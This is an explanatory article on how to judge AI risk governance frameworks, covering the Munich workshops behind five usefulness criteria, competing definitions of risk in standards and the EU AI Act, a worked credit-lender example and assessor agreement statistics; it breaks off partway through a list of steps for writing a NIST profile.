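# How to judge whether an AI risk governance framework is useful in practice

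## What AI risk governance frameworks are and where the five criteria come from

An AI risk governance framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems and who in the organisation is responsible for doing so. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies publish such frameworks, and many organisations write their own. A framework may be voluntary guidance or binding law. Frameworks differ in what they count as a risk, how much procedure they require and whom they hold responsible.

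An organisation choosing an AI risk governance framework needs a way to judge whether it will change how the organisation works. Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, proposed five criteria for a useful framework after two workshops with AI practitioners: balance, extendability, representation, transparency and long-term orientation. The criteria are a sensible starting point, although the evidence for them is thin.

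### Risk management and risk governance

A harm is an injury or loss to people, organisations, society or the environment. Most engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, though standards bodies have published competing definitions. Risk management is the recurring work of dealing with risks, usually in a cycle of four steps.

Suppose a company screens job applicants with an AI model. Its staff first identify what could go wrong, for instance that the model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. They assess that risk by running the model on past applications and estimating how many people it would affect each year and how badly. Next they treat the risk with a measure called a control, such as retraining the model, adding a human review of rejections, or no longer using the model. Then they monitor rejection rates every month,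 because the pool of applicants changes and a control that worked before may stop working. They repeat these steps based on what they find.

Many frameworks use a version of this cycle. Hohma and colleagues take theirs from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management. In *Advancing accountability in AI*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, asks organisations to define, assess, treat and govern risks at each stage of an AI system's life. Deussen (2022), in slides for a workshop on AI standards, compared the risk standards for machinery and medical devices with the general one and conjectured that the processes are comparable even where scope and focus differ.

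If he is right, the steps give little reason to prefer one framework to another. Frameworks differ more in risk governance, meaning the roles, rules and decision rights that determine who manages the risk, who makes decisions and who answers for the result. In the hiring example, testing the model for uneven rejection rates is part of risk management, while governance determines who orders the test, sees the result and may switch the model off. A company can test well and still fail because the analyst who finds the problem has nobody to report it to.

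### Four frameworks an organisation is likely to meet

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023), is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, deploys or buys AI systems. It divides the work into four functions: Govern covers culture, roles and procedures; Map establishes the setting in which a system operates and the risks that arise there; Measure analyses and tracks those risks; and Manage prioritises and acts on them. NIST also describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness. It acknowledges that these qualities can conflict, since a gain in privacy can reduce accuracy, and leaves each organisation to resolve the conflicts. NIST states that the listed actions are not a checklist, and organisations may choose those that suit their resources. This makes the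 framework easy to adopt and almost impossible to fail, and two organisations can both follow it while having few practices in common.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its AI risks, assess how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Adoption is also voluntary, but unlike with the NIST framework, an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, so a customer can require certification in a contract.

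The EU AI Act is a law binding companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the European Union, including suppliers based elsewhere. Its duties depend on the category of system. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024), a survey of AI safety research, lists the categories as unacceptable risk, high risk, general-purpose AI, limited risk and minimal risk. The Act prohibits practices with unacceptable risk and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. Most of its duties fall on high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, notes that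 Article 55 requires model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages.

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes for its own most capable models. It covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control, and typically commits the developer to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The report adds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A company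 that only uses other firms' models would read a framework like this to learn about a supplier rather than adopt one itself.

A hypothetical lender runs 60 AI systems, including a credit-scoring model that handles 40,000 applications a year and a language-model assistant that 120 loan officers use. Its managers must choose a framework, adapt one, or show that their existing one works.

### The two Munich workshops

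Hohma and colleagues set out to study accountability, not to grade frameworks. They asked who must answer for harm caused by an AI system, to whom, and by what standard. Earlier writers had argued that AI creates gaps in accountability, either because people look for someone to blame when a machine made the decision, or because the provider could not have predicted what the machine would do. Hohma and colleagues reasoned that questions of accountability are mostly about harms, so established methods for governing risk might answer them. They wanted to know why practitioners had trouble applying those methods to AI.

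The Chair of Automotive Technology and the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), both at the Technical University of Munich, ran the workshops. Their industry partner, the technology company Fujitsu, co-funded the study, set its overall goal and took part in the sessions. The IEAI described the partners' aim as an accountability framework that would define what AI needs for approval on the European and global market. A company with products to sell therefore helped frame the question, although the authors disclose Fujitsu's role and its involvement doesn't discredit the findings.

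Eighteen people, including three organisers, met online in March 2022. Eight worked in academia and ten in the private sector, with backgrounds ranging from engineering and data science to law and sustainability. The organisers recruited the other participants through professional social media and personal contacts. An open discussion of the most pressing challenges produced eight topics, which the authors sorted into two groups. Data bias, explainability, privacy and safety concern a system's design, while trust, education, regulation and the question of which systems to build at all concern its use. The distinction matters in practice because a provider controls its own design decisions but has much less control over what a customer does with the product.

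The participants then split into groups to work on three cases. In one, a car manufacturer considers a faster driving style for its self-driving vehicles because customers find them slow. In another, a care home brings in robots that lift elderly residents and help them walk. In the third, set out in TUM IEAI's *Accountability Requirements for AI Applications* (2022), an agency scores people's creditworthiness from personal features and sells the scores to banks and insurers without disclosing the model to the buyers or the public. Each group listed risks, then possible responses and the parties responsible for them.

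The credit group identified the risks of biased data, doubtful consent where the model draws on historical data, a lack of explanations, and speed. A fast algorithm leaves people less time to intervene, so a mistake can have large effects before anyone notices. The group held the agency, the regulator and the data broker responsible for biased data. For privacy, it added the agency's customers and the people whose data the model uses.

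Across all three cases, participants assigned responsibility for nearly every risk to the AI provider, followed by regulators, but did not discuss who within the provider should carry it. They also talked more about risks to society, users and organisations than about technical faults such as poor accuracy or weak security. Hohma and colleagues suspect that the participants' backgrounds and the event's ethical framing led to this emphasis, and they caution against concluding that technical risks matter less.

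TUM IEAI held the second workshop, on tools, in June 2022, again online. Three of the 19 participants were organisers. The other 16 worked in industry, and some of them had attended in March. The organisers first presented the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and the draft AI Act, then asked the other participants two yes-or-no questions through an online polling tool. Thirteen said they perceived AI risks in their everyday work, one said no and two did not vote. Two said they used any methodology or technical tool to cope with those risks, eleven said no and three did not vote.

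Thirteen people answered the question about tools, and they were not a random sample of practitioners. Even if they had been, a share of 2 in 13 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 2% to 45% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Hohma and colleagues infer that practitioners do not find current approaches suitable enough to apply. The poll is weak evidence for that, because participants also reported other possible reasons for not using tools: they lacked awareness of existing approaches, and smaller companies lacked the resources to develop their own.

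Four open questions followed. The software displayed the answers as word clouds, pictures of the words people typed, usually with the more frequent ones larger.

- Asked what worked in current risk management tools, participants named the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), oversight, awareness and some technical methods for detecting bias. They also named the AI Act, which was then only a draft and which the organisers had just presented to them.
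- Asked what did not work, they pointed above all to unclear accountability. Other answers were missing feedback from stakeholders and the public, a lack of clarity, and "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has thought of yet.
- Their everyday difficulties included having no process to follow, no plan for putting things right, too little expertise, and AI systems whose workings they could not inspect.
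- From a good tool they wanted clarity, ease of use for experts and non-experts alike, human involvement, room for adaptation and a long-term view.

In the discussion afterwards, participants rejected a single solution for everyone. They preferred a generic model that prevents common mistakes, with add-ons for particular contexts.

Eleven of the 16 people in the room had just said that they used no method or tool, so at most five could have been criticising tools they currently used. The other criticisms must rest on past experience, reading or general impressions. They may still be accurate, and it is a problem if a tool looks unusable to people who don't use it. But these criticisms are closer to reasons for not adopting a tool than to reports of problems in using one.

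In the last exercise, two groups designed a risk management process on a prepared one-page template. One group chose fairness as its risk. The other chose unanticipated human impact, meaning harm from uses the developer never intended. Each group sketched a proactive process to prevent the harm and a reactive one to respond after it happens. All the sketches had essentially the same steps: analyse the problem, plan a response, carry it out, and test the outcome with users. The shared template may explain some of this similarity.

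The groups differed more over who should do the work. In the proactive processes, they assigned the early steps (goals and strategy) mainly to management and the later ones (implementation and testing) to development teams. In the reactive processes, they spread responsibility across all teams throughout. They saw a role for outside actors, public and private, at every step. The authors conclude that established risk management ideas carry over to AI, and the sketches support that as far as untested designs can.

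### From complaints to five criteria

Hohma and colleagues analysed their discussion notes, the poll answers, the groups' online whiteboard and the canvases. They counted how often each topic came up and took frequency as a sign of urgency, but they also kept topics raised only once. They then turned the drawbacks that participants saw in current methods into requirements.

*Balance* refers to the balance between specialisation and generalisation. Participants had complained that they lacked processes tailored to their own organisation, but also that many frameworks did not carry over from one setting to another, leaving no uniform procedure. The authors suggest a common foundation of standardised rules, with extensions for each sector.

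*Extendability* is a framework's ability to take in new material. Risks change, new technologies bring new ones, and legislators pass new rules, so a framework should avoid rigid recommendations and be easy to extend and adapt, even to developments its writers did not foresee.

*Representation* combines two requirements. The first is that the framework should be complete. Many existing tools are highly specialised and miss whole kinds of risk, above all negative effects on people. The second is that it should draw on input from different stakeholders, from experts in the field to the global population. The authors present this input as a way to reach completeness, but an organisation can have either without the other. A team of specialists can write a full list of risks without speaking to anyone the system affects, and a broad public consultation can focus on a single risk that is in the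 news.

The *transparency* criterion applies to the framework, not the AI model. Experts and non-experts should both be able to understand and use the framework, and it should show who is responsible for what within the process. The workshop material also uses the word for participants' complaints about opaque models, but this is a separate problem, since a framework can be clear even if nobody can explain the model it governs.

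*Long-term orientation* means continuous monitoring and updating, so that the organisation can identify and prevent unexpected or unintended risks as they change. This overlaps with extendability, and the paper does not sharply distinguish the two. One workable distinction is that extendability concerns whether the document has room for new risks, while long-term orientation concerns the work people must keep doing to find them after the launch.

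Participants in the second workshop named unclear accountability as the chief failing of current tools, but accountability is not one of the five criteria and appears in the list only as a benefit of transparency. Hohma and colleagues treat clear responsibilities as something a framework must contain, along with training, means of communication and ways to examine effects on people. A reader who applies only the five criteria could therefore approve a framework that is balanced, extendable, representative, transparent and durable but names nobody who can stop a project.

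Accountability does return in six calls for action, which the authors address to regulators and organisations:

1. Provide a clear and standardised definition of risks.
2. Standardise risk governance, so that organisations know which risks to address and how.
3. Provide clear accountability frameworks that settle who is responsible for risks and for managing them.
4. Develop methods that are transparent, widely understandable and practical along the full process chain.
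5. Include evaluations of the impact on humans in risk management.
6. Clarify how to handle unforeseen events, including who is responsible for them.

The authors found partial answers in the draft AI Act. Its risk categories helped to define which risks matter, and Article 17 required providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. But the draft did not standardise how providers should do this, and leaving such points open also left the problem of balance unsolved.

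The evidence behind the criteria is limited. Hohma and colleagues call their work exploratory and acknowledge its main weaknesses: it covers no topic in much depth, they did not transcribe or analyse the conversations systematically, and the few participants may not represent practitioners at large. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI accountability probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do. Counting how often a topic comes up also favours topics that are easy to raise in a group, and it would miss any risk that nobody in the room had encountered.

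The evidence for the criteria is also limited, because they are inferred from what participants found lacking. For example, participants complained that a long-term view was missing, so a good framework should have one. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to give comparable teams two versions of a framework, such as one in plain language and one not, and count the risks each team found and the controls it put in place. Hohma and colleagues did not do this and did not set out to.

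The criteria are general enough to apply to newer frameworks, although the workshops took place before any of the four frameworks described above existed in final form. NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023, the day after the Munich paper appeared, and ChatGPT was first released to the public five months after the second workshop. Participants were therefore judging an earlier generation of tools, and none of their three cases involved a language model. The workshops cannot show whether the participants' complaints also apply to the newer frameworks.

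### What the authors built next

TUM IEAI announced that the project's second year would examine responsibilities inside organisations, a gap left by the first workshop, with a special focus on the financial sector. This led to an organisational framework for AI accountability, which the institute opened for comment from 11 September to 8 October 2023. TUM IEAI's *Consultation on the proposed "Organizational Framework for AI Accountability"* describes the core idea as breaking ethical obligations down into concrete actions at each step of an AI system's development. For example, a general obligation to be fair is hard to assign, but a named person can be made responsible for checking the training data for missing groups before training begins. At each step, the organisation identifies risks to ethical principles and acts to prevent or reduce them, measuring and monitoring throughout.

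The institute asked academics, policymakers and industry experts to judge the framework's quality, usefulness and effectiveness. Like the workshops, this consultation collected opinions, and opinions about a draft are a poor guide to what happens once staff have to use it.

TUM IEAI's *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI Systems* (2024) also lists among its outputs a method for assessing how far a credit-scoring application adheres to ethical principles. TUM IEAI reported that work on the financial sector had included a four-hour session in which experts from insurance, fintech and financial services worked on measurable characteristics for the ethics of AI applications. Such a method could help a lender examine its scoring model, but it doesn't assess the framework around the application. None of the listed outputs tests the five criteria, and no outside team appears to have checked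 whether frameworks that meet the criteria change what organisations do or prevent more harm than frameworks that don't.

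## Defining the risks to be governed

Hohma and colleagues put a clear, standardised definition of risks first among their calls for action. The definition determines what staff enter in the risk register, the list in which an organisation records its risks and its response to each one. If the definition leaves out a kind of loss, staff have no reason to record it, and nobody gets the job of reducing it.

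### Definitions in standards and law

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the 2018 wording, and ISO (2022) kept it in ISO 31073, a risk vocabulary standard. An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. A bank that expects 3% of its loans to fail therefore faces a risk that 5% will fail and also a risk that only 1% will. ISO limits this vocabulary to risks that organisations face.

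Safety engineers, by contrast, define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the term covers only bad outcomes. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, uses this definition in its advice to people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51, but the Act does not define harm and clearly covers more than physical damage. Recital 5 mentions psychological, societal and economic harm, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to help providers meet these duties. The opening pages of the draft, available through iTeh Standards' *AI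 Risk Management*, use the same two components of risk, probability and severity. They also state that the document is not for managing risks to organisations, which is the main use of ISO 31000.

NIST's framework falls between the two approaches. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be positive or negative. It covers harm to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment.

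These differences mostly reflect what each definition is for. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that economists sometimes treat risk as variability and that in finance the word can mean uncertainty about returns. They choose the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the possible losses extend well beyond the developer. They add that many experts reject ISO's inclusion of good outcomes in the definition of risk. This objection has some force in AI governance, because a manager could use an expected gain in speed to offset an expected injury to someone else.

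### Hazards are not risks

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whereas a risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that AI researchers often use the two words interchangeably. She reserves a third word, threat, for security events that can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In her example, the hazard is a language model producing biased text that harms some groups more than others. To turn this into a risk, an assessor adds a severity ("critical", because many people could suffer consequential errors) and a likelihood ("occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10).

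The assessor also has to say what the probability refers to. Suppose the hypothetical lender's scoring model wrongly refuses 0.5% of applicants. The probability of a wrong refusal is 1 in 200 per application, which falls in Khlaaf's "occasional" band. Over a year with 40,000 applications, at least one wrong refusal is practically certain. Severity changes too, from one person's loss to the losses of everyone the model wrongly refused that year. Two assessors using the same definition and data can therefore put the fault in different corners of a risk matrix, the grid of likelihood against impact that many organisations use to rank risks.

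Confusing hazards with risks can also lead people to misread the capability tests in frontier safety frameworks. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a test score is an input to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. To estimate the risk from a model that can write malicious code, an assessor also has to estimate how many attackers will use it, against whom, and how much damage they will do.

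Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a finer division from disaster research, where risk depends on the hazard, exposure (who or what is in its way) and vulnerability (how easily they suffer harm). In slides from May 2026, Schiaffonati applies this to deepfakes, which fall under limited risk in the AI Act but can be very risky when many people see them. Guide 51 already allows for much of this, since its notion of probability includes exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. The extra detail is useful to a lender because a wrong refusal does little harm to an applicant who can get the same loan elsewhere, but much more to one who cannot.

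Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), notes that the French word *risque* can also mean a hazard. The draft European standard has official versions in English, French and German, so its drafters have to distinguish risk from hazard in French, which often uses one word for both.

### What the lender would record

If the hypothetical lender's model wrongly refuses 0.5% of 40,000 applicants a year, it harms 200 people. If each loses 600 euros, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, they lose 120,000 euros in total. Most will never learn that the refusal was a mistake. If two of them complain successfully and receive 5,000 euros each, the lender loses 10,000 euros.

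Comparing this fault with a second invented one shows how the definitions affect priorities. In the second, the language-model assistant fails for one working day a year, which costs the lender 250 euros for each of its 120 loan officers, or 30,000 euros. Applicants get their answers a day later but lose no money.

| Definition | Wrong refusals | Assistant outage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073, with profit as the objective | 10,000 euros in compensation | 30,000 euros |
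| ISO/IEC Guide 51, read literally | Nothing, unless a refusal damages health or property | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, read cautiously | 200 people, who lose 120,000 euros | Nothing |
| NIST | 120,000 euros for applicants and 10,000 euros for the lender | 30,000 euros |

A manager who looks only at the lender's losses would fix the assistant first, because the outage costs three times as much as the complaints, but one who looks at applicants' losses would fix the scoring model and might never discuss the outage.

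Some of these entries are open to argument. A literal reader of Guide 51 could leave out the refusals, since paying more interest is neither an injury nor damage to property in the ordinary sense. Under the AI Act, a provider could argue that a random scoring error breaches no fundamental right, though its case would be much weaker if the errors fell mainly on women or one ethnic group. The two amounts in the NIST row shouldn't be added together, because the lender pays its 10,000 euros to two of the same 200 people.

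The estimate of the lender's own loss is probably too low as well. Counting the interest it would have earned on 200 sound loans could move the refusals up its list. But refused applicants never get to repay, so the lender has no direct record of which refusals were mistakes. This would also make the 0.5% hard to establish, and a low figure in the register may only mean that nobody has checked.

The definitions differ here because the people who choose to run the model are not the people refused loans. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and notes that one person may have several of these roles. A driver speeding alone on an empty road has all three. At the lender, managers decide, the lender benefits and applicants bear most of the loss. Khlaaf's related point about specifications is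 that engineers have to look for harm from systems that work as intended as well as from those that fail. A scoring model can meet its target for loan defaults, and so serve the lender's objective, while rejecting hundreds of applicants who would have repaid.

The choice of definition also affects which responses count as dealing with a risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation may transfer a risk to someone else or accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes both options from its account of mitigation because neither reduces harm. If the lender bought insurance against complaints, it could mark its 10,000-euro risk as treated, but the model would still refuse the same 200 people.

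Under ISO's definition, wrong refusals would also be a risk if the lender adopted "no more than 40 wrong refusals a year" as an objective. The 2022 vocabulary links objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, and applicants are plainly among them. The weakness is that the organisation chooses its own objectives, so a framework built on ISO 31000 protects outsiders only if those objectives include their interests. A person assessing such a framework should check this first.

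### Four things that organisations could standardise

People who call for "standardised definitions" may mean shared terms, a shared format for recording risks, shared categories, or shared thresholds for acceptable risk. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

Work on shared terminology has advanced the most, at least within each tradition. IEC's vocabulary repeats the Guide 51 definition, and the draft European standard devotes about 15 of its 71 pages to terms, many of them taken from the AI Act with small changes. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned technical report that will give an overview of key terms across the European standards, but for information only. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) observe in *The AI risk repository* that people across the wider field still use the same word for different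 problems and different words for the same problem.

The disagreement extends well beyond standards bodies. The *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* to the 2026 review *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* list the 81 English-language texts the review included, among them the Munich study. Each text had to discuss, at least minimally, what risk means in connection with AI. The reviewers excluded texts that, for example, listed ten prominent risks of AI without discussing this, because they would have had to guess what the writers meant. The included texts come from fields such as tort law, computer science, disaster research, studies of press coverage and virtue ethics. This range suggests that a common wording will be hard to reach, since a lawyer deciding who pays damages and a psychologist studying public fear have little reason to adopt each other's definition.

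The most developed work on a shared format is a pair of machine-readable vocabularies for the AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). In computing, an ontology is a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them that lets software search and combine records. AIRO provides the structure for describing a use of AI and its risks, and VAIR fills it with ordered lists of terms from the Act and from ISO standards, including ISO 31073.

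With a format like this, the hypothetical lender could record each of its 60 systems in the same way, then use software to find those that affect loan applicants and have no control in place. It could also pass the record to a regulator or customer whose software uses the same vocabulary. Golpayegani and colleagues began while the EU was still negotiating the Act and worked through seven versions of the text between April 2021 and July 2024. They have since merged both vocabularies into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which is more likely to be kept up to date because a community group at the web standards body W3C maintains it. The vocabularies cover AI systems and leave out general-purpose models, so the lender could describe its assistant but not the supplier's model underneath.

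Analysts who share a format can still describe the same risk differently. One could enter 200 refused applicants as the consequence of the scoring fault and another could enter 10,000 euros in compensation, and both records would be valid. The shared format would at least make the difference easy to find.

There has been less progress on shared categories, although Golpayegani and colleagues survey many proposals. Eticas, an algorithm auditing firm, sorts AI risks into 10 main groups, while a taxonomy linked to the AIAAIC incident repository sorts harms into 9 groups with 69 subdivisions. IBM sorts risks by where they originate, such as training data or a model's output. Because these lists follow different principles, renaming their headings isn't enough to match them. Biased lending, for example, belongs under training data in a list of origins and under discrimination or financial loss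 in a list of harms. Both entries are correct, but the first is more useful to an engineer looking for the cause and the second to a complaints officer.

There are almost no shared thresholds for acceptable risk. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", but gives no figure. The draft European standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. If two lenders each had 40,000 applicants a year, one could tolerate wrongly refusing 0.1% of them and the other 1%. Both might satisfy the standard with well-documented criteria, although the first would harm 40 people a year and the second 400.

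### The state of the European standard

A European standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the definitions in prEN 18228 could eventually have much more influence than those in voluntary guidance. The standard has not yet been harmonised. According to iTeh Standards, the draft went to national standards bodies for a formal round of comments, called an enquiry, on 7 May 2026, and publication is listed for 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German public comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

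The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers can therefore already follow a harmonised standard for organising their quality work, but there is not yet one for deciding which risks are acceptable.

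The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. An organisation choosing a framework now would be unwise to treat the draft's wording as final. But it can safely start recording the probability and severity of harm to people, since the Act defines risk that way.

### Whether assessors agree

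A definition is of little practical use if two competent people apply it to the same system and reach different answers. The lender's scoring model is easy to classify because the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. The lender's assistant is harder to classify. If loan officers use it only to correct their letters, an assessor would probably not call it high-risk. If it summarises an applicant's finances before the officer decides, one assessor may consider this preparatory work, which the Act exempts in some cases, while another may consider it an assessment of creditworthiness.

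Little published evidence shows how often trained assessors would put the same AI systems in the same classes under the Act. Golpayegani and colleagues write formal questions whose answers must be in a record before software can identify a high-risk system. This should reduce careless differences between assessors, but it can't resolve a dispute over what the assistant is for, because a person has to enter the purpose.

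Ordinary risk scoring is also likely to produce disagreement. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that companies' scores for likelihood and impact depend heavily on personal judgement. The first estimate someone hears tends to anchor later ones, and a team that wants to launch has an incentive to call a risk manageable. They propose replacing a general estimate of how likely a biased outcome is with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and how often bias incidents have occurred before. This evidence is easier to check than a hunch, but someone still has to choose and weight the factors. Because the method adds up scores, good results on several minor factors could also hide a very bad result on an important one.

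An organisation can test agreement among its own assessors at little cost. It asks two of them to classify the same systems separately and compares the results. The percentage on which they agree is misleading by itself, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

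A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors sort the hypothetical lender's 60 systems into high-risk and other, and each calls 30 of them high-risk. If they had labelled systems at random in those proportions, they would both say "high-risk" for a quarter of the systems and "other" for another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 42 systems, or 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, meaning 40% of the possible improvement over chance.

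The correction matters most when one class is rare. Suppose instead that each assessor calls only 6 of the 60 systems high-risk, and they agree on 54 systems. Their agreement rate is 90%, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only about 0.44. Both assessors flagged only 3 of the 9 systems that at least one of them flagged. If the lender relied on either assessor alone, it would miss 3 systems that the other considered high-risk.

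With 60 systems, the kappa of 0.4 in the first example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.63, so the lender should not read much into a small change from one year to the next. A high kappa also doesn't mean that the assessors are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake. The most useful result is probably the list of systems on which they disagreed, because it shows which words in the definition need work.

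### Whether everyone needs the same definition

The most obvious objection to a single definition of risk is that people need the word for different purposes. *A Multidisciplinary Review into the Evolution of Risk Concepts* (Xu, Reniers and Yang, 2024) describes a concept that different fields define and handle differently. A treasurer has to consider gains as well as losses, but a safety engineer who did the same might approve a dangerous machine because it was profitable. ISO itself accepts that specialists may need to replace its terms with those of their own discipline.

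Agreeing on values is harder than agreeing on vocabulary. Whoever defines harm decides whose losses count, and "the current values of society" gives little guidance where society disagrees. The choice between "risk" and "harm" also matters. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published the criticism that companies can draw attention away from existing damage by presenting it as a speculative risk. For example, a register entry titled "risk of incorrect refusal" would make the lender's 200 wrong refusals a year sound hypothetical.

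Technical committees that few outsiders follow do much of the work of defining AI risk for European law. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about that work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Technical experts can say how often a model errs, but they have no special authority to say how many wrong refusals an applicant should have to put up with.

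A standard may also fix a definition too early. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a procedure that lets the European bodies skip the final formal vote on an AI standard after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next version. The bodies call this an exceptional and temporary response to urgent demand, and Golpayegani and colleagues note that the deadline for the standards has already passed. But a good objection raised during the enquiry could have no effect on the first published text, and companies will have built their registers around that text by the time the next version appears.

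Those who see no need for a single definition of risk would instead have each organisation declare its own and publish a table that translates it into the others. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*, from the UK's product safety regulator, shows why an explicit declaration helps. It defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, but notes that some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance as a stand-in for the likelihood of a hazard. A reader who knows this will not mistake a score based on missing paperwork for an estimate of injuries.

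For most organisations this alternative is good enough, and it is available now. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU must still use the Act's definition for its duties under the Act. The alternative also works only if the register contains the information needed to apply the other definitions. If the hypothetical lender records only "10,000 euros", no table can convert that back into 200 people. If it records the number of applications, the error rate, the loss per person and who bears the loss, it can calculate the figure for any of the definitions. Even a complete register would not reconcile a lender that tolerates 40 wrong refusals with one that tolerates 400, because they can define risk in the same way and still disagree about how much of it applicants should bear.

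## Balance between general rules and particular needs

Staff who agree on what counts as a risk still need to know what to do about their particular system. Suppose a data scientist at the hypothetical lender consults the NIST framework. She learns that she should evaluate the scoring model for fairness, but not which fairness measure to use or how large a difference between groups is too large. A specialised toolkit for measuring bias in credit models would help her choose a measure, but it would not help a colleague who needs to know whether the language-model assistant can reveal one applicant's data to another.

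Participants in the Munich workshops complained about both problems, and other practitioners also complain about general frameworks. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and weekly discussions with industry experts. It concludes that most frameworks offer broad categories of risk with little specific guidance, and often fail to meet the needs of particular sectors. For example, a hospital has to deal with patient privacy and biased diagnoses, while a bank may be more concerned about cybersecurity.

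The workshop participants proposed a common core with add-ons, but Hohma and colleagues do not specify what belongs in each. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining general processes, such as risk assessment, with detailed requirements for known problems of a particular technology, which is one way to divide the material. The general processes should last longer. The EU drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent, so Allison-Hope and colleagues doubt that its more specific provisions will fit what came later. They are mostly current and former Google staff, and their advice is based on points they found themselves repeating to others. It is opinion informed by experience, which they did not test.

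Within an organisation, the core could contain whatever changes slowly or must be comparable across systems, such as the list of AI systems, the format of risk records and the rule for assigning risk tiers. The add-ons would contain the methods, such as a fairness measure for credit scoring or a test for data leaks in an assistant.

### Writing a profile of the NIST framework

A profile is a version of a general framework adapted to one sector, technology or use. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several kinds. A use-case profile applies the framework to a setting such as hiring, while a cross-sectoral profile covers something many sectors share, such as the use of large language models. NIST's profile for generative AI, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, is cross-sectoral. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risks now and a target profile of the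 outcomes it wants, then compare the two to find the gaps.

NIST prescribes no template for a profile. CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, provides one. Following it, the lender would write a profile for its scoring model in five steps:

1. State the objective and scope, including what the profile leaves out.
2. Identify the readers, the system's users and the people it affects indirectly.
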